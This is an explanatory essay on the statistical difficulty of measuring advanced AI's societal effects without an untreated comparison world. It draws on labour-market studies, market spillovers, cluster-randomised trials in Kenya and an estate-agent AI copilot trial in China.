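# Measuring the Societal Effects of Advanced AI Without an Untreated World

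## What would it mean to measure AI's effect on a society?

The societal effects of advanced AI are the changes in work, schooling, politics, health and other parts of society that would not have happened without AI systems. Most attempts to measure them date from after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model (a program that learns from huge quantities of text to write prose, computer code and answers to questions). This work belongs to causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with the effects of causes. It centers on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the cause had been absent or different. To learn what a job-training scheme achieved, an economist can usually look for similar people who never joined it. But AI reached almost every society within a few years, and no comparable society went without it.

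Most of the evidence so far concerns jobs. Even the narrow question of whether AI has reduced the hiring of young programmers involves most of the difficulties of measuring AI's effect on a society.

### Has AI reduced the hiring of young programmers?

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could do or already does. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81), which is the paper's headline figure. Employers produced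 the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

"Had it kept pace" describes an unobserved world in which young people's employment grows as fast in AI-exposed occupations as in others. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) does not equate that world with one without AI. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations was already diverging during the pandemic. When the researchers accounted for how many graduates each occupation employs, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrank from about 18 percentage points to about 9. In a summary of the findings, they ask whether AI is causing the changes and reply, "We cannot yet answer that question definitively."

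*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a study by two economists at the US Federal Reserve Board, compares the employment of American coders of all ages with two hypothetical paths. The first extends the 2016 to 2019 trend in a straight line, and actual employment is still fairly close to it. The second assumes that coders kept a constant share of the workforce in each industry, so that their numbers rose and fell with the industries that employ them. Since ChatGPT appeared, coder employment has grown about 3% a year more slowly than on this second path, a shortfall of roughly 500,000 jobs over three years. Crane and Soto warn against reading this as half a million jobs destroyed, since many would-be coders will have found other work and the figure leaves out any effect of AI on the demand for labour in general.

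The same count of coders can therefore be described as roughly on trend or as half a million short. A third description of that count comes from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, which finds little evidence that AI has depressed employment in highly exposed occupations and notes that growth in coding-heavy jobs has slowed but remains positive. This is compatible with Crane and Soto's shortfall, because a workforce can grow and still be smaller than it would otherwise have been.

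### Potential outcomes

Statisticians define the effect of a treatment on a unit, such as a person, a firm or a town, as Y(1) − Y(0). Y(1) is the unit's outcome if it is treated, that is, exposed to the thing under study, and Y(0) is its outcome if it is untreated. Only one of these outcomes ever happens, so nobody can observe the difference. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. His example is a ten-year-old who spends a year on a new arithmetic course. We can observe the child's score at the end of that year, but not the score the same child would have earned from the standard course in the same year.

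The problem exists even when cause and effect seem obvious. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on feels sure the switch caused it because they assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark. If the bulb had been flickering by itself all evening, they would no longer be sure.

Holland described two ways round the problem. The one he called scientific assumes, for example, that a laboratory instrument behaves today as it did yesterday, or that two carefully prepared samples are alike in every way that matters, so that one observation can stand in for the missing one. Crane and Soto's straight line relies on a bolder assumption of the same kind, since it takes the coders of 2016 to 2019 as a guide to the coders of 2026. Nobody can test such an assumption directly, and careful work can only make it more or less believable.

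The way he called statistical gives up on the single unit and asks for the average effect over a population, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E stands for an average. Different people can supply the two averages. The danger is that the treated and the untreated may be different sorts of people. If the effect is the same size for everyone, a raw comparison of the two groups yields

observed difference = true effect + (E[Y(0)] among the treated − E[Y(0)] among the untreated).

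The term in brackets is the gap that would have existed between the two groups without treatment. For young workers in exposed jobs, it would include the pandemic's effects on graduates' schooling. Random assignment removes this gap on average. The two groups would have fared alike on average without the treatment, so the observed difference between them estimates the true effect. When researchers cannot assign treatment at random, they usually make a weaker assumption, set out in *Causal Inference* (2025), that treatment is as good as random among people with the same recorded characteristics.

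Data identify an effect if unlimited observations, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its size. A larger sample makes an estimate less noisy, but it can't make up for a lack of identification. ADP's records already cover millions of workers, and ten times as many would not show whether to correct for the share of graduates in each occupation, because the figures would look the same under two explanations. Occupations with many graduates may have suffered from a separate shock to education, in which case the smaller, corrected estimate is better. Or AI may replace the formal knowledge that graduates acquire, in which case the correction removes part of AI's own effect.

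### When one person's exposure changes another's outcome

To identify the average effect, random assignment also requires that one unit's treatment not change another unit's outcome. Statisticians include this condition in the stable unit treatment value assumption and call a breach of it interference or a spillover. The usual example is vaccination, because my risk of infection depends on whether my neighbours are vaccinated as well as on whether I am. Labour markets have many similar links. A software firm that adopts AI may take contracts from a rival that has not, and the rival then hires fewer people although it counts as untreated. A trial on some firms can therefore mislead about the effect of all firms adopting AI.

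Writing Y(0) for a programmer's outcome without AI assumes that there is only one such outcome. If there are spillovers, her outcome may depend on whether a tenth or nine tenths of other programmers use AI. Outcomes indexed only by a unit's own treatment are then not well defined, according to *Identification and estimation of treatment and interference effects in observational studies* (2016). A full description needs everyone's exposure, written Y(z₁, z₂, …, z_N), with one z for each of the N members of the society, equal to 1 if that person uses AI and 0 if not.

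The whole-society effect takes the two extremes of that list. It is

Y(everyone exposed) − Y(nobody exposed),

averaged over all members of the society. Researchers who run experiments on online platforms call it the global average treatment effect. It equals the ordinary average effect only if there are no spillovers, as *Regression adjustments for estimating the global treatment effect in experiments with interference* (2018) explains. The fundamental problem now returns at a higher level. Holland's statistical solution needs many units, some treated and some not, and here the society as a whole is the unit. There is one of it, and it is heading towards exposure.

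### Which world without AI?

"Nobody exposed" can describe several different worlds. Holland insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. For AI, the alternative could be no AI at all, the same AI five years later, or AI that companies built and sold differently, for instance mainly to assist workers and seldom to replace them. The invented figures below show how much the choice of alternative matters. Suppose employers in some country actually hire 80,000 young programmers in 2026 and 60,000 in 2035.

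| Imagined alternative | Hires in 2026 | AI's effect in 2026 | Hires in 2035 | AI's effect in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 100,000 | −20,000 | 120,000 | −60,000 |
| The same AI, five years later | 100,000 | −20,000 | 70,000 | −10,000 |
| AI developed differently | 95,000 | −15,000 | 100,000 | −40,000 |

In 2026 the world without AI and the world with delayed AI look the same, because chatbots have not yet arrived in the delayed world. By 2035 they differ, and the delay has postponed most of the change without preventing it. Every number in the effect columns is a correct answer to "what did AI do to hiring?", and which one a person needs depends on the decision they face. A legislator weighing a pause needs the comparison with delay, because the comparison with no AI would greatly overstate what a pause could achieve. Someone choosing which kinds of product to subsidise or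 restrict needs the comparison with a different AI.

Some evidence suggests that AI's effects depend on the kind of AI. Using records of how people use the chatbot Claude, Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work alongside it. Among 22-to-25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in handing tasks over. Working alongside AI had no clear relation with employment at that age, and a small positive one for workers in their forties. These are correlations, but if they reflect causal effects, a different mix of AI products would have affected young people's hiring differently.

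Even a comparison with "no AI at all" needs a date for AI's arrival. Crane and Soto use November 2022 as their dividing line but remark that the arrival of language models for coding "is not a single event", since GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, was available earlier and later models were much better. A statistical test for breaks in their series placed the break in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. They think it more plausible that the test merged two separate breaks, one at the end of the pandemic and one after ChatGPT's release. They also point out that a firm may freeze hiring because it expects AI to replace workers soon, before the tools have saved it any time. An untreated world would then have to lack the expectation as well as the software. Rubin's condition of stable treatment values also fails, because in the 1986 wording that *Regression and Causality* (2020) reproduces,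 it requires that the treatment have no unrepresented versions, and "exposure to AI" has many.

### Why so few people count as untreated

Economists call a technology general-purpose if most sectors use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions. Steam power and electricity are the standard examples. The US Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* stresses that such technologies change how people work in many jobs and industries. Crane and Soto see signs that generative AI is one. If it is, that would complicate measurement even if its effects were modest, because researchers usually make up for a missing counterfactual by finding people the cause did not reach, and a technology used in most sectors may leave few of them.

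Direct use of AI is already widespread. A survey by Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, put adoption among American workers in the mid-to-high 30 per cent range at the end of 2025. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found that most employers in exposed occupations had begun chatbot initiatives, but found no measurable change in earnings or recorded hours. Many people still don't use AI, but they may not show what the world would be like without it, because expectations about AI can affect them too. Hartley and colleagues found that American workers, whether or not they use AI at work, see on average a 20% chance of losing their job to it within two years. Someone who believes this may save more, change occupation or put off buying a house.

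The AI company Anthropic calculated that 30% of American workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, are in jobs whose tasks hardly appear in its usage data. These workers are the closest thing to an untreated group in the US labour market. But a graduate who can't find a programming job may become a bartender instead. The exposed group then has one fewer worker and the comparison group has one more, so the gap between them grows by two even though total employment is unchanged. The gap also misses any effect that AI has on all groups equally, for instance through prices or overall demand. Economists call this omission the missing intercept.

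### Four different claims

When people say nobody can measure AI's effect on society, they may mean that nobody can run an experiment on the whole society, that no data could identify the effect, that researchers can bound the effect but not determine its exact value, or that the answer will come too late to act on. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

Almost certainly, nobody can run an experiment that withholds AI from a random half of a set of similar, isolated countries. But people learn a great deal about causes without experiments, as Holland's light switch shows. Without an experiment, an estimate of AI's effect depends on how good the reasons are for believing some account of the society without AI. Crane and Soto, for example, tried their method on bank tellers, whose numbers in the United States stayed flat from about 1980. The method implies that teller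 employment would have grown dramatically had tellers kept their share of the banking workforce, which fits what one would expect from the spread of cash machines.

The claim that no data identify the effect is much stronger, and it is incomplete unless it states its assumptions, since identification always depends on them. If anyone's exposure may affect anyone else in any way, the claim is probably true. *Global Average Treatment Effects for Individualized Randomization Experiments with Aggregate Data* (2026) states that identification may be impossible without some structure on the spillovers. It also proves that the effect of treating everyone is identifiable from summary data under four assumptions. The most important is that other people's treatment matters only through the fraction of people treated, not through who they are. This is reasonable for a marketplace that matches buyers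 with sellers but doubtful for AI and jobs. Adoption by a large employer's managers would be unlikely to have the same consequences as adoption by the same number of students, and the same rate of use amounts to a different treatment with each new generation of models. The dispute is then about particular assumptions, which people can examine one at a time.

With weaker assumptions, researchers can estimate a range for AI's effect instead of a single number. Suppose that everyone in a society is exposed to AI and that 70% of its young adults have jobs. Their employment rate without AI must lie between 0 and 100%, so the effect lies between −30 and +70 percentage points, a range so wide that it is nearly useless. Adding the assumption that AI did not raise young people's employment narrows the range to between −30 and 0. Statisticians call this approach partial identification, and *Principal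 Stratum Strategy* (2020), a paper on drug trials, warns that such ranges are often too wide to be informative. The 9-to-18-point range in the payroll study is narrower because it relies on more assumptions. It holds only if the graduate share is the main thing that could have distorted the comparison, and the true effect of AI could lie outside it. How narrow a range needs to be depends on the decision, and a wide one can be enough if every value in it supports the same choice.

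Even if measurements come late, the effect may still be identifiable in principle. Large, sudden effects are the easiest to identify. As Anthropic notes, unemployment jumped so sharply in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic that the cause was clear without elaborate statistics. Slow effects are harder to identify, sometimes even in hindsight. Economists still disagree about how many jobs industrial robots and Chinese imports eliminated. Anthropic's comparison of exposed and unexposed workers could detect a difference in unemployment of about one percentage point, but has so far found no difference distinguishable from zero. Anthropic did find that the rate at which 22-to-25-year-olds start jobs in the most exposed occupations has dropped by 14% since 2022, though this result is only just statistically significant.

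The other findings have similar timing. The shortfall of coders that Crane and Soto found widened noticeably only in mid-2024, a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. The payroll gap for young workers was 15% in July 2025 and 19% eleven months later, and the researchers who found it still call it descriptive. Anthropic is settling on its measures now, before large effects appear, so that later observers don't choose them after seeing the results. The Stanford group has begun to update its main figures every month. Both steps make numbers available sooner, but a monthly series that compares exposed with less exposed workers is still subject to every doubt about that comparison.

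## Why can a trial on some people mislead about the effect on everyone?

Random assignment would remove the main doubt about the payroll comparisons, that the groups may differ for reasons other than AI. A company that controls who gets an AI tool can often run the experiment itself. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments on an online retail platform that used generative AI for tasks such as refining shoppers' search queries and writing product descriptions. Sales rose, but the paper cautions that some shoppers may only have bought sooner, or bought one kind of product in place of another. The experiments also leave out the responses of competing shops, which might cut their prices or advertise more. A trial inside one shop cannot show whether shoppers would spend more in total if every shop had the same tools, or whether the shops would only take customers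 from one another.

### The argument in four steps

The case against inferring society-wide effects from such trials runs as follows.

1. A trial measures the difference in outcomes between people who received a treatment and people who did not.
2. In a connected society, treating some people changes conditions for both groups, for instance through prices, wages or competition for jobs.
3. This change grows with the share of people treated.
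4. The difference that a trial measures therefore need not match the effect of treating everyone, either in size or in sign.

The argument applies even to a trial with perfect randomisation and millions of participants. *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression* (Albrecht, 2025) gives the example of a concert. Someone who stands up sees better than the person behind, and a researcher could measure that advantage accurately, but it would be wrong to conclude that everyone would see better if everyone stood.

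### A hundred firms

Minton and Mulligan (2024), in *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects*, work through an industry in which the same thing happens to firms' earnings. The figures here are invented, but the set-up is theirs. A hundred identical firms each sell 10 units of the same product at $10, so each earns $100. The price elasticity of demand is −0.5, which means that a 1% fall in price leads buyers to buy about 0.5% more. If the firms together bring Q units to market, the price at which buyers will take them all is

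P = 10 × (Q / 1,000)^−2.

AI now raises a firm's output by 20%, from 10 units to 12, at no extra cost. If one firm adopts it, the industry sells 1,002 units and the price falls to $9.96. The adopter earns about $119.50 (12 × $9.96), and each of the other firms earns $99.60. If all hundred firms adopt it, the industry sells 1,200 units, the price falls to $6.94 and each firm earns about $83.30. The table shows some cases in between.

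| Firms using AI | Price | Each adopter earns | Each non-adopter earns | Gap between them | Adopter's change from $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9.96 | $119.5 | $99.6 | +$19.9 | +$19.5 |
| 10 | $9.61 | $115.3 | $96.1 | +$19.2 | +$15.3 |
| 50 | $8.26 | $99.2 | $82.6 | +$16.5 | −$0.8 |
| 99 | $6.97 | $83.6 | $69.7 | +$13.9 | −$16.4 |
| 100 | $6.94 | $83.3 | – | – | −$16.7 |

Minton and Mulligan distinguish three quantities that people often confuse. The gap is the difference between adopters and non-adopters, which is what a trial measures. With one adopter, it is +$19.9. The effect on the treated is the difference between what adopters earn and what they would have earned had nobody adopted. With one adopter, it is +$19.5. The scale effect is the effect of treating the whole market, comparing every firm having AI with none having it. It is −$16.7, and it corresponds to the whole-society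 effect, but for a single market.

The gap between adopters and non-adopters differs from the effect on the treated by whatever happened to the non-adopters. With a single adopter, each non-adopter loses only 40 cents, but the 99 of them together lose about $39.50. That is twice what the adopter gained, and it leaves the industry as a whole $20 worse off. With fifty adopters, the trial would show a $16.50 advantage for AI although no firm had gained anything, because the whole advantage would consist of the non-adopters' losses.

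For small changes, and as long as treating everyone would move both groups alike, Minton and Mulligan show that

effect on the treated = λ × (effect of treating the whole market) + (1 − λ) × gap,

where λ is usually close to the share of the market that is treated. In a small trial λ is nearly zero, so the effect on the treated almost equals the gap. Researchers might take this agreement as a sign that spillovers are unimportant. In fact it holds whatever the whole-market effect is.

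A bigger trial does not solve the problem either. In every row of the table where the two groups can be compared, adopters earn exactly 20% more than non-adopters, because they sell 20% more at the same price. This gap would be the same if demand were more elastic, but the effect of universal adoption would be different. With an elasticity of −1, the fall in price would exactly offset the extra output, and earnings would not change. With an elasticity of −2, each firm would earn about $9.5 more. We therefore cannot tell these markets apart from the gap alone, however many firms take part in the trial.

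A trial can mislead because its result and the effect on the whole market depend on different choices by buyers. According to Minton and Mulligan's analysis of demand, the gap between treated and untreated sellers reflects how readily buyers switch between them, while the whole-market effect reflects how readily buyers switch between this product and everything else they could buy. For example, a trial might show that clients strongly prefer programmers who use AI, but the effect on programmers' earnings when they all use it depends on how much more software people want once it becomes cheaper.

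The firms' loss is also a gain for buyers, who paid $10,000 for 1,000 units before and now pay about $8,333 for 1,200. Even a perfect measurement of the firms' revenue would therefore give the wrong answer about whether AI made this society richer.

Comparing treated and untreated groups can also understate the effect on everyone. Early studies of American cigarette taxes compared states that raised the tax with states that did not, and found that shop prices rose by nearly the amount of the tax. Minton and Mulligan point out that manufacturers may set a single wholesale price for the whole country. If so, a tax increase in one state would also raise prices in the comparison states, and the difference between states would leave out that part of the effect. A national tax would then raise prices by more than that difference.

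### How large is the discrepancy outside an invented market?

*General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (Heckman, Lochner and Taber, 1998) examined the usual way of predicting how tuition policy affects college enrolment. Economists compared students who faced different tuition fees in different places, estimated how strongly enrolment responded, and applied that response to the whole nation. But a national subsidy produces more graduates, which lowers the extra pay a degree brings and so makes college less attractive.

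The researchers built a model that matched the US economy of the mid-1980s and simulated a $500 increase in the tuition subsidy, paid for by a tax. With wages held fixed, as the usual method assumes, college attendance rose by 5.3%. Once wages adjusted, it rose by 0.46%, so the usual method overstated the long-run effect more than tenfold.

Both numbers come from the model, since nobody observed the same country with and without the subsidy. The smaller one also depends on whether students foresee the fall in graduate pay. When Heckman and colleagues assumed that they do not, the short-run effect came much closer to the usual estimate. The tenfold error therefore applies in the long run, or when students foresee the fall in pay.

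The model also shows why a comparison group may be hard to find. People who would skip college with or without the subsidy pay more tax, but their wages rise because there are now fewer workers without degrees. People who would attend college either way see the value of their degree fall. The subsidy changes both groups' wages, so neither group's wages show what would have happened without it.

For a student who goes to college because of the $500 subsidy, the wage gain from a degree barely changes, from about 29% with wages fixed to 28% after they adjust. The usual method can therefore estimate this gain almost correctly while badly misjudging how many such students there will be.

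Some trials with job seekers have varied the share of people who got help from one area to another, which let researchers observe the effect on those who got none. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) reports a trial of a French programme that helped unemployed young people find work. After eight months, those assigned to the programme were more likely to have a stable job than those who were not. But the gains faded, and they came partly at the expense of eligible young people outside the programme, especially where jobs were scarce. The researchers concluded that the programme had very little net benefit. The displacement is direct evidence for the second step of the argument, that treating some people changes conditions for others.

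*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence among these trials for the third step, that the change grows with the share treated. Unemployed people were given an online dashboard with vacancies and suggestions of occupations to try. In regions where fewer than half of job seekers received the advice, it raised recipients' working hours and earnings by 8.5 to 9.5%. Where more than three quarters received it, recipients did about as well as the control group, and significantly worse than recipients in the regions with less advice. Data on applications suggest that the advice changed which vacancies people competed for. A small trial of this dashboard would have led a government to expect a gain of about 9% from giving it to everyone.

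The third step does not always hold in such a simple form, because spillovers can help as well as harm, and they can level off. Vaccination protects unvaccinated people more as coverage rises, but once there are too few susceptible people to sustain an outbreak, further doses give them little extra protection. The argument requires only that conditions with everyone treated differ from conditions during the trial.

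### Cover letters written by AI

When many people adopt a tool, other things change besides prices and wages. Employers can learn something about an applicant from a carefully tailored cover letter partly because it takes effort to write. If AI removes that effort, employers may learn less from everyone's letters, including those of applicants who still write their own.

Two research teams have studied this on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a brief letter. In April 2023 the site gave subscribers to its higher-priced plans a button that writes a letter tailored to the job. Employers could not see who had the button or who had used it.

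*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025, revised November 2026) used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change after the tool's launch among workers who had access with the change among those who didn't. Subscription plans, not random assignment, determined access. Before the launch, the workers who got the tool were sending about 19 applications per active week, against 2 for the others.

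Access to the tool made letters match the job posts more closely. It also raised the chance of a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, by 0.38 percentage points from a base of 7.37%, an increase of 5.2%. The researchers call the callback result suggestive, because it does not hold up if the two groups' callback rates would have drifted apart slightly without the tool. *Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026) reports two field experiments in which AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but brought no more interview invitations.

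Meanwhile the market around these workers changed. Before the launch, employers were more likely to call back applicants whose letters were closely tailored, but that link weakened by 52% afterward. It weakened by 36% even among letters written without the site's tool, though some of those writers may have used ChatGPT. Freelancers who kept tailoring their letters by hand therefore seem to have lost part of the reward for it. Employers relied more on reputation instead, and the link between callbacks and a worker's record on the site grew 22% stronger.

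Cui and colleagues show in symbols why their comparison of workers misses this change. Let Y(d, m) be a worker's outcome, where d is 1 if the worker has the tool and 0 if not, and m is the state of the market, m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it. For a worker who gets the tool, the full effect of its arrival is

Y(1, m₁) − Y(0, m₀) = [Y(1, m₁) − Y(0, m₁)] + [Y(0, m₁) − Y(0, m₀)].

The first bracket is the advantage of having the tool in a market where others have it. The second is the effect of the new market on someone without the tool. If the new market affects both groups equally, subtracting one group's change from the other's cancels the second bracket and leaves only the first. This is the missing intercept problem within a single website.

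The 52% figure was observed, but it is less certain that the tool caused it. The researchers had no version of Freelancer.com without the button for comparison, and OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much improved language model, five weeks earlier. Their statistical analysis accounts for GPT-4, but it assumes that GPT-4's effects had settled within a month.

The share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project did not visibly change, and average bids stayed stable. The effect on the number of hires across the whole market was therefore about zero over the first five months. Any extra callbacks for workers with access would probably otherwise have gone mostly to other applicants. These totals do not show whether employers were hiring different people.

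*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) addresses that question with about 61,000 coding jobs posted on the same site between January 2021 and July 2024. In the observed data, the average job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT's release and 63 after it. Before the release, a letter that was more tailored by one standard deviation (a measure of how much letters typically vary) improved an applicant's chances as much as bidding about $26 less. By the spring and summer of 2024, it improved them only as much as bidding about $15 less.

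But nobody can see a freelancer's ability directly, and AI may also have changed what freelancers can do and which jobs employers post. Galdin and Silbert therefore used a model, which assumes that abler workers find it easier to put effort into an application. They inferred workers' ability and their cost of doing the job from the prices workers asked and the time they spent on each application before ChatGPT. They then simulated the same market with letters from which employers learn nothing.

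In the simulation, employers hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Visible characteristics such as ratings explain only about 3% of the differences in ability, so employers choose more by price, and abler workers tend to charge more. The share of jobs filled falls only slightly, from 40.9% to 40.2%, which is consistent with the flat totals that Cui and colleagues observed.

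The 19% and 14% figures come from a model, not from observation. They describe a limiting case in which letters are worthless, whereas real letters in 2024 had kept some of their value. They also depend on the assumption about effort and ability. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain in theory. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) uses a different model to show that applicants' access to AI can either increase or decrease the mistakes of the people who select them. The observed results establish that employers now give tailored letters less weight, but the claim that abler workers lose jobs as a result still rests on a model.

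### When a trial does give the right answer

The fourth step is only that a trial's result can differ from the effect on everyone. If one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, Minton and Mulligan's three quantities are equal. This holds for the physical output of the hundred firms, since an adopter makes 12 units and a non-adopter 10 however many firms adopt. A trial that measures output therefore gives the correct whole-market effect, but the same trial gets the sign of the effect on earnings wrong.

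In many isolated tasks, a person's results with AI depend little on how many others use it. Examples are how long a programmer takes to finish a set exercise and how much arithmetic a pupil learns from an AI tutor at home. But the number of other users strongly affects what the programmer earns and whether the pupil wins a place at a selective school. Trials are therefore better evidence of how AI affects people's performance and learning than of how it affects outcomes such as pay and school admission.

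The discrepancy is also small when the links between people are weak. If the hundred firms supplied a tiny part of a world market, their extra output would hardly move the price, and each would gain nearly the full $20 even if all adopted AI. This holds only if firms elsewhere do not adopt it too.

Sometimes the question concerns a single adopter. Minton and Mulligan give the example of a small country considering a policy that another small country has tried. Comparing the country that tried it with its neighbours is then the right guide, because the rest of the world stays as it was. A firm deciding whether to buy an AI tool is in a similar position. In the hundred-firm market, the first firm to adopt gains $19.5, and the last gains about $13.7, because it would otherwise be stuck at $69.7 while its rivals earn $83.6. Every firm does better by adopting, whatever the others do, but once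 all have adopted, every firm earns less than it did at the start. The trial correctly predicts that AI will spread through this industry, but not how that spread will affect the firms' earnings.

Researchers can sometimes recover the whole-market effect from a partial trial if they have a second comparison group that the spillovers don't reach. Suppose ten of the hundred firms adopt AI, and researchers also follow an identical but isolated market in which no firm has it. The non-adopters in the first market earn $3.9 less than the firms in the second. Scaling that loss from a tenth of the firms adopting to all of them gives a loss of about $39 per firm. Adding back the $19 advantage of having AI leaves a loss of about $20, reasonably close to the true loss of $16.7. The remaining error comes from assuming that the price changes in proportion to the number of adopters.

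With only one adopter, the loss to detect would be 40 cents in $100, which ordinary fluctuations in earnings would hide. Minton and Mulligan point out that, in general, trials with a small treated share have little power to measure spillovers. The calculation therefore needs both a sizeable treated share and a similar market that AI has not reached, and such markets become harder to find as AI spreads.

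## Can trials on whole groups capture what trials on individuals miss?

Researchers can create a market without AI if they give out the technology by village, neighbourhood or town instead of by person. People mostly work, shop and compete near home, so a town where everyone has the tool and a town where nobody does are small versions of the two worlds that the whole-society effect compares. If researchers also vary the share of people treated from place to place, as the French job-search trial did, they can see how the effect changes as the tool spreads.

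### How the design works

Suppose a government tests an AI assistant for job seekers in 90 similar towns. It randomly assigns 30 towns to get no assistant, 30 to offer it to a random half of their job seekers, and 30 to offer it to all of them. A year later, the government counts how many job seekers have found work. The results below are invented.

| Job seekers offered the assistant | In work, with it | In work, without it | In work, whole town |
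|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% | 50% |
| Half | 56% | 46% | 51% |
| All | 51% | – | 51% |

In the half-treated towns, employment is 10 points higher among people with the assistant than among people without it, and a trial on individuals would measure that difference. Giving the assistant to everyone raises employment by only 1 point, because the assistant mostly moves jobs from one person to another. People in the half-treated towns who lack the assistant do 4 points worse than people in towns that never had it, presumably because they lost vacancies to people with the assistant.

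The group design allows people in the same town to affect one another. It assumes only that treating one town does not affect another, which is easier to believe if the towns are far apart.

The price of this weaker assumption is precision. People in the same town share employers and local news, so their outcomes move together, and each additional resident adds little new information. If each group has m people and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, then N participants are worth only as much as

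N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

participants in a trial on individuals. With 68 towns of 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.05, the 68,000 participants count for about 1,300. Enrolling more residents would hardly help, because the number can never exceed 68 / 0.05 = 1,360. Only more towns would.

### Cash in Kenyan villages

Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, used this design to study what happens to a local economy when many of its poor households receive a large sum of money. Between 2014 and 2017, the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000, or three quarters of a recipient household's annual spending, to each of more than 10,500 households in a rural part of western Kenya. At its peak, the programme paid out over 15% of the treated villages' annual output.

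The researchers divided 653 villages into 68 groups and randomly assigned 33 groups to a high share of treatment and 35 to a low one. They then randomly chose two thirds of the villages in the high-share groups and one third in the low-share groups. In the chosen villages, every household with a thatched roof, which the charity used as a sign of poverty, received the money. About a third of households qualified. Their neighbours with metal roofs and everyone in the other villages received nothing. The team then surveyed over 8,000 households, counted and sampled local firms, and recorded prices in all 61 local markets every month.

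But people shopped and worked across village boundaries, and the average household lived within 2 km of seven other villages. In a plain comparison, firms in treated villages took in about $30 less per household per year than firms in control villages, a difference far too small to distinguish from zero. (Dollar figures are adjusted for Kenya's lower prices. On that basis, the transfer was worth $1,871.) Taken alone, this comparison would suggest that the cash did nothing for local business.

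Egger and colleagues therefore replaced the simple split between treated and control villages with an equation that takes account of distance. In simplified form it is

outcome = α + β × (cash paid to one's own village) + γ × (cash paid to other villages within 2 km).

The random draw put much more money near some villages than others, so the researchers could estimate γ, the effect of neighbours' cash, as well as β. By these estimates, firms' revenue rose by 65% in the treated villages and 48% in the control villages. The plain comparison between the two groups had missed the gain because both shared it.

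Households show a similar pattern. Eighteen months after the payments began, recipients were spending about $339 a year more than they would have without the programme, and non-recipients about $335 more, a 13% rise for each group. Non-recipients' extra income came mainly from higher wages. Prices rose by only 0.1% on average, and by less than 1% in the months with the largest payments. Unlike in the French job-search trial, the spillovers were helpful. Egger and colleagues tentatively attribute this to spare capacity in many local firms. The average non-farm business saw about two customers an hour, and a mill owner who is waiting for customers can grind more grain at little extra cost.

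The researchers estimate a transfer multiplier of about 2.5, meaning that each dollar transferred raised local output by about $2.50. Even with a trial on this scale, the estimate is quite uncertain. Its standard error is about 1.4, and the researchers could reject a multiplier of 1 only weakly, even after combining two separate ways of measuring output. Few surveys took place in the months just after the payments, when recipients probably spent the most.

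Wiebe (2024), in *Reanalysis of Egger et al. (2022)*, re-ran the analysis with the original data, found no coding errors and trusts the main results. He also found that the spillovers were uneven. Households with metal roofs spent about $466 more a year in treated villages and $355 more in control villages. Thatched-roof households in control villages, who were as poor as the recipients but got no money, spent only $21 more, which is indistinguishable from zero. Wealth does not explain the pattern, since metal-roof households with fewer assets gained at least as much as those with more. It remains unclear why roof type matters so much.

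An ordinary trial would have been nearly right about the recipients. It would have compared them with thatched-roof households in control villages, and because the spillovers hardly reached those households, the comparison gives a gain of $294, against the full estimate of $339. But it would not have surveyed the metal-roof households, which made up most of the population and received most of the spillovers. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, now estimates that spillovers to non-recipients are worth 60% to 70% as much as the direct benefit to recipients. It raised its assessment of the programme partly because of this trial.

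### An AI tool for estate agents

Cong, Hui and Zhou (2025), in *AI Copilots in Real Estate*, report a neighbourhood-level trial of an AI tool on China's largest platform for resale homes. In January 2019 the platform gave its agents a copilot inside the app where they chat with clients. It recommended homes to buyers and drafted replies to them, and it suggested price changes and wrote listings for sellers. The agents saw the suggestions and could ignore them.

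About a month later, the company randomly chose 34 of 68 neighbourhoods in Jinan, a city of about 9 million people, and switched the copilot off there for roughly 11 months, telling agents that the feature was under maintenance. Agents in the other 34 kept it. In the neighbourhoods without the copilot, 52.7% of listed homes sold within three months. The share was about 11 percentage points higher where agents had the copilot. Among homes that sold, sellers in those neighbourhoods waited about 31% less time and buyers spent about 36% less time searching. Prices were about 4.8% higher, and both buyers and sellers gave better ratings.

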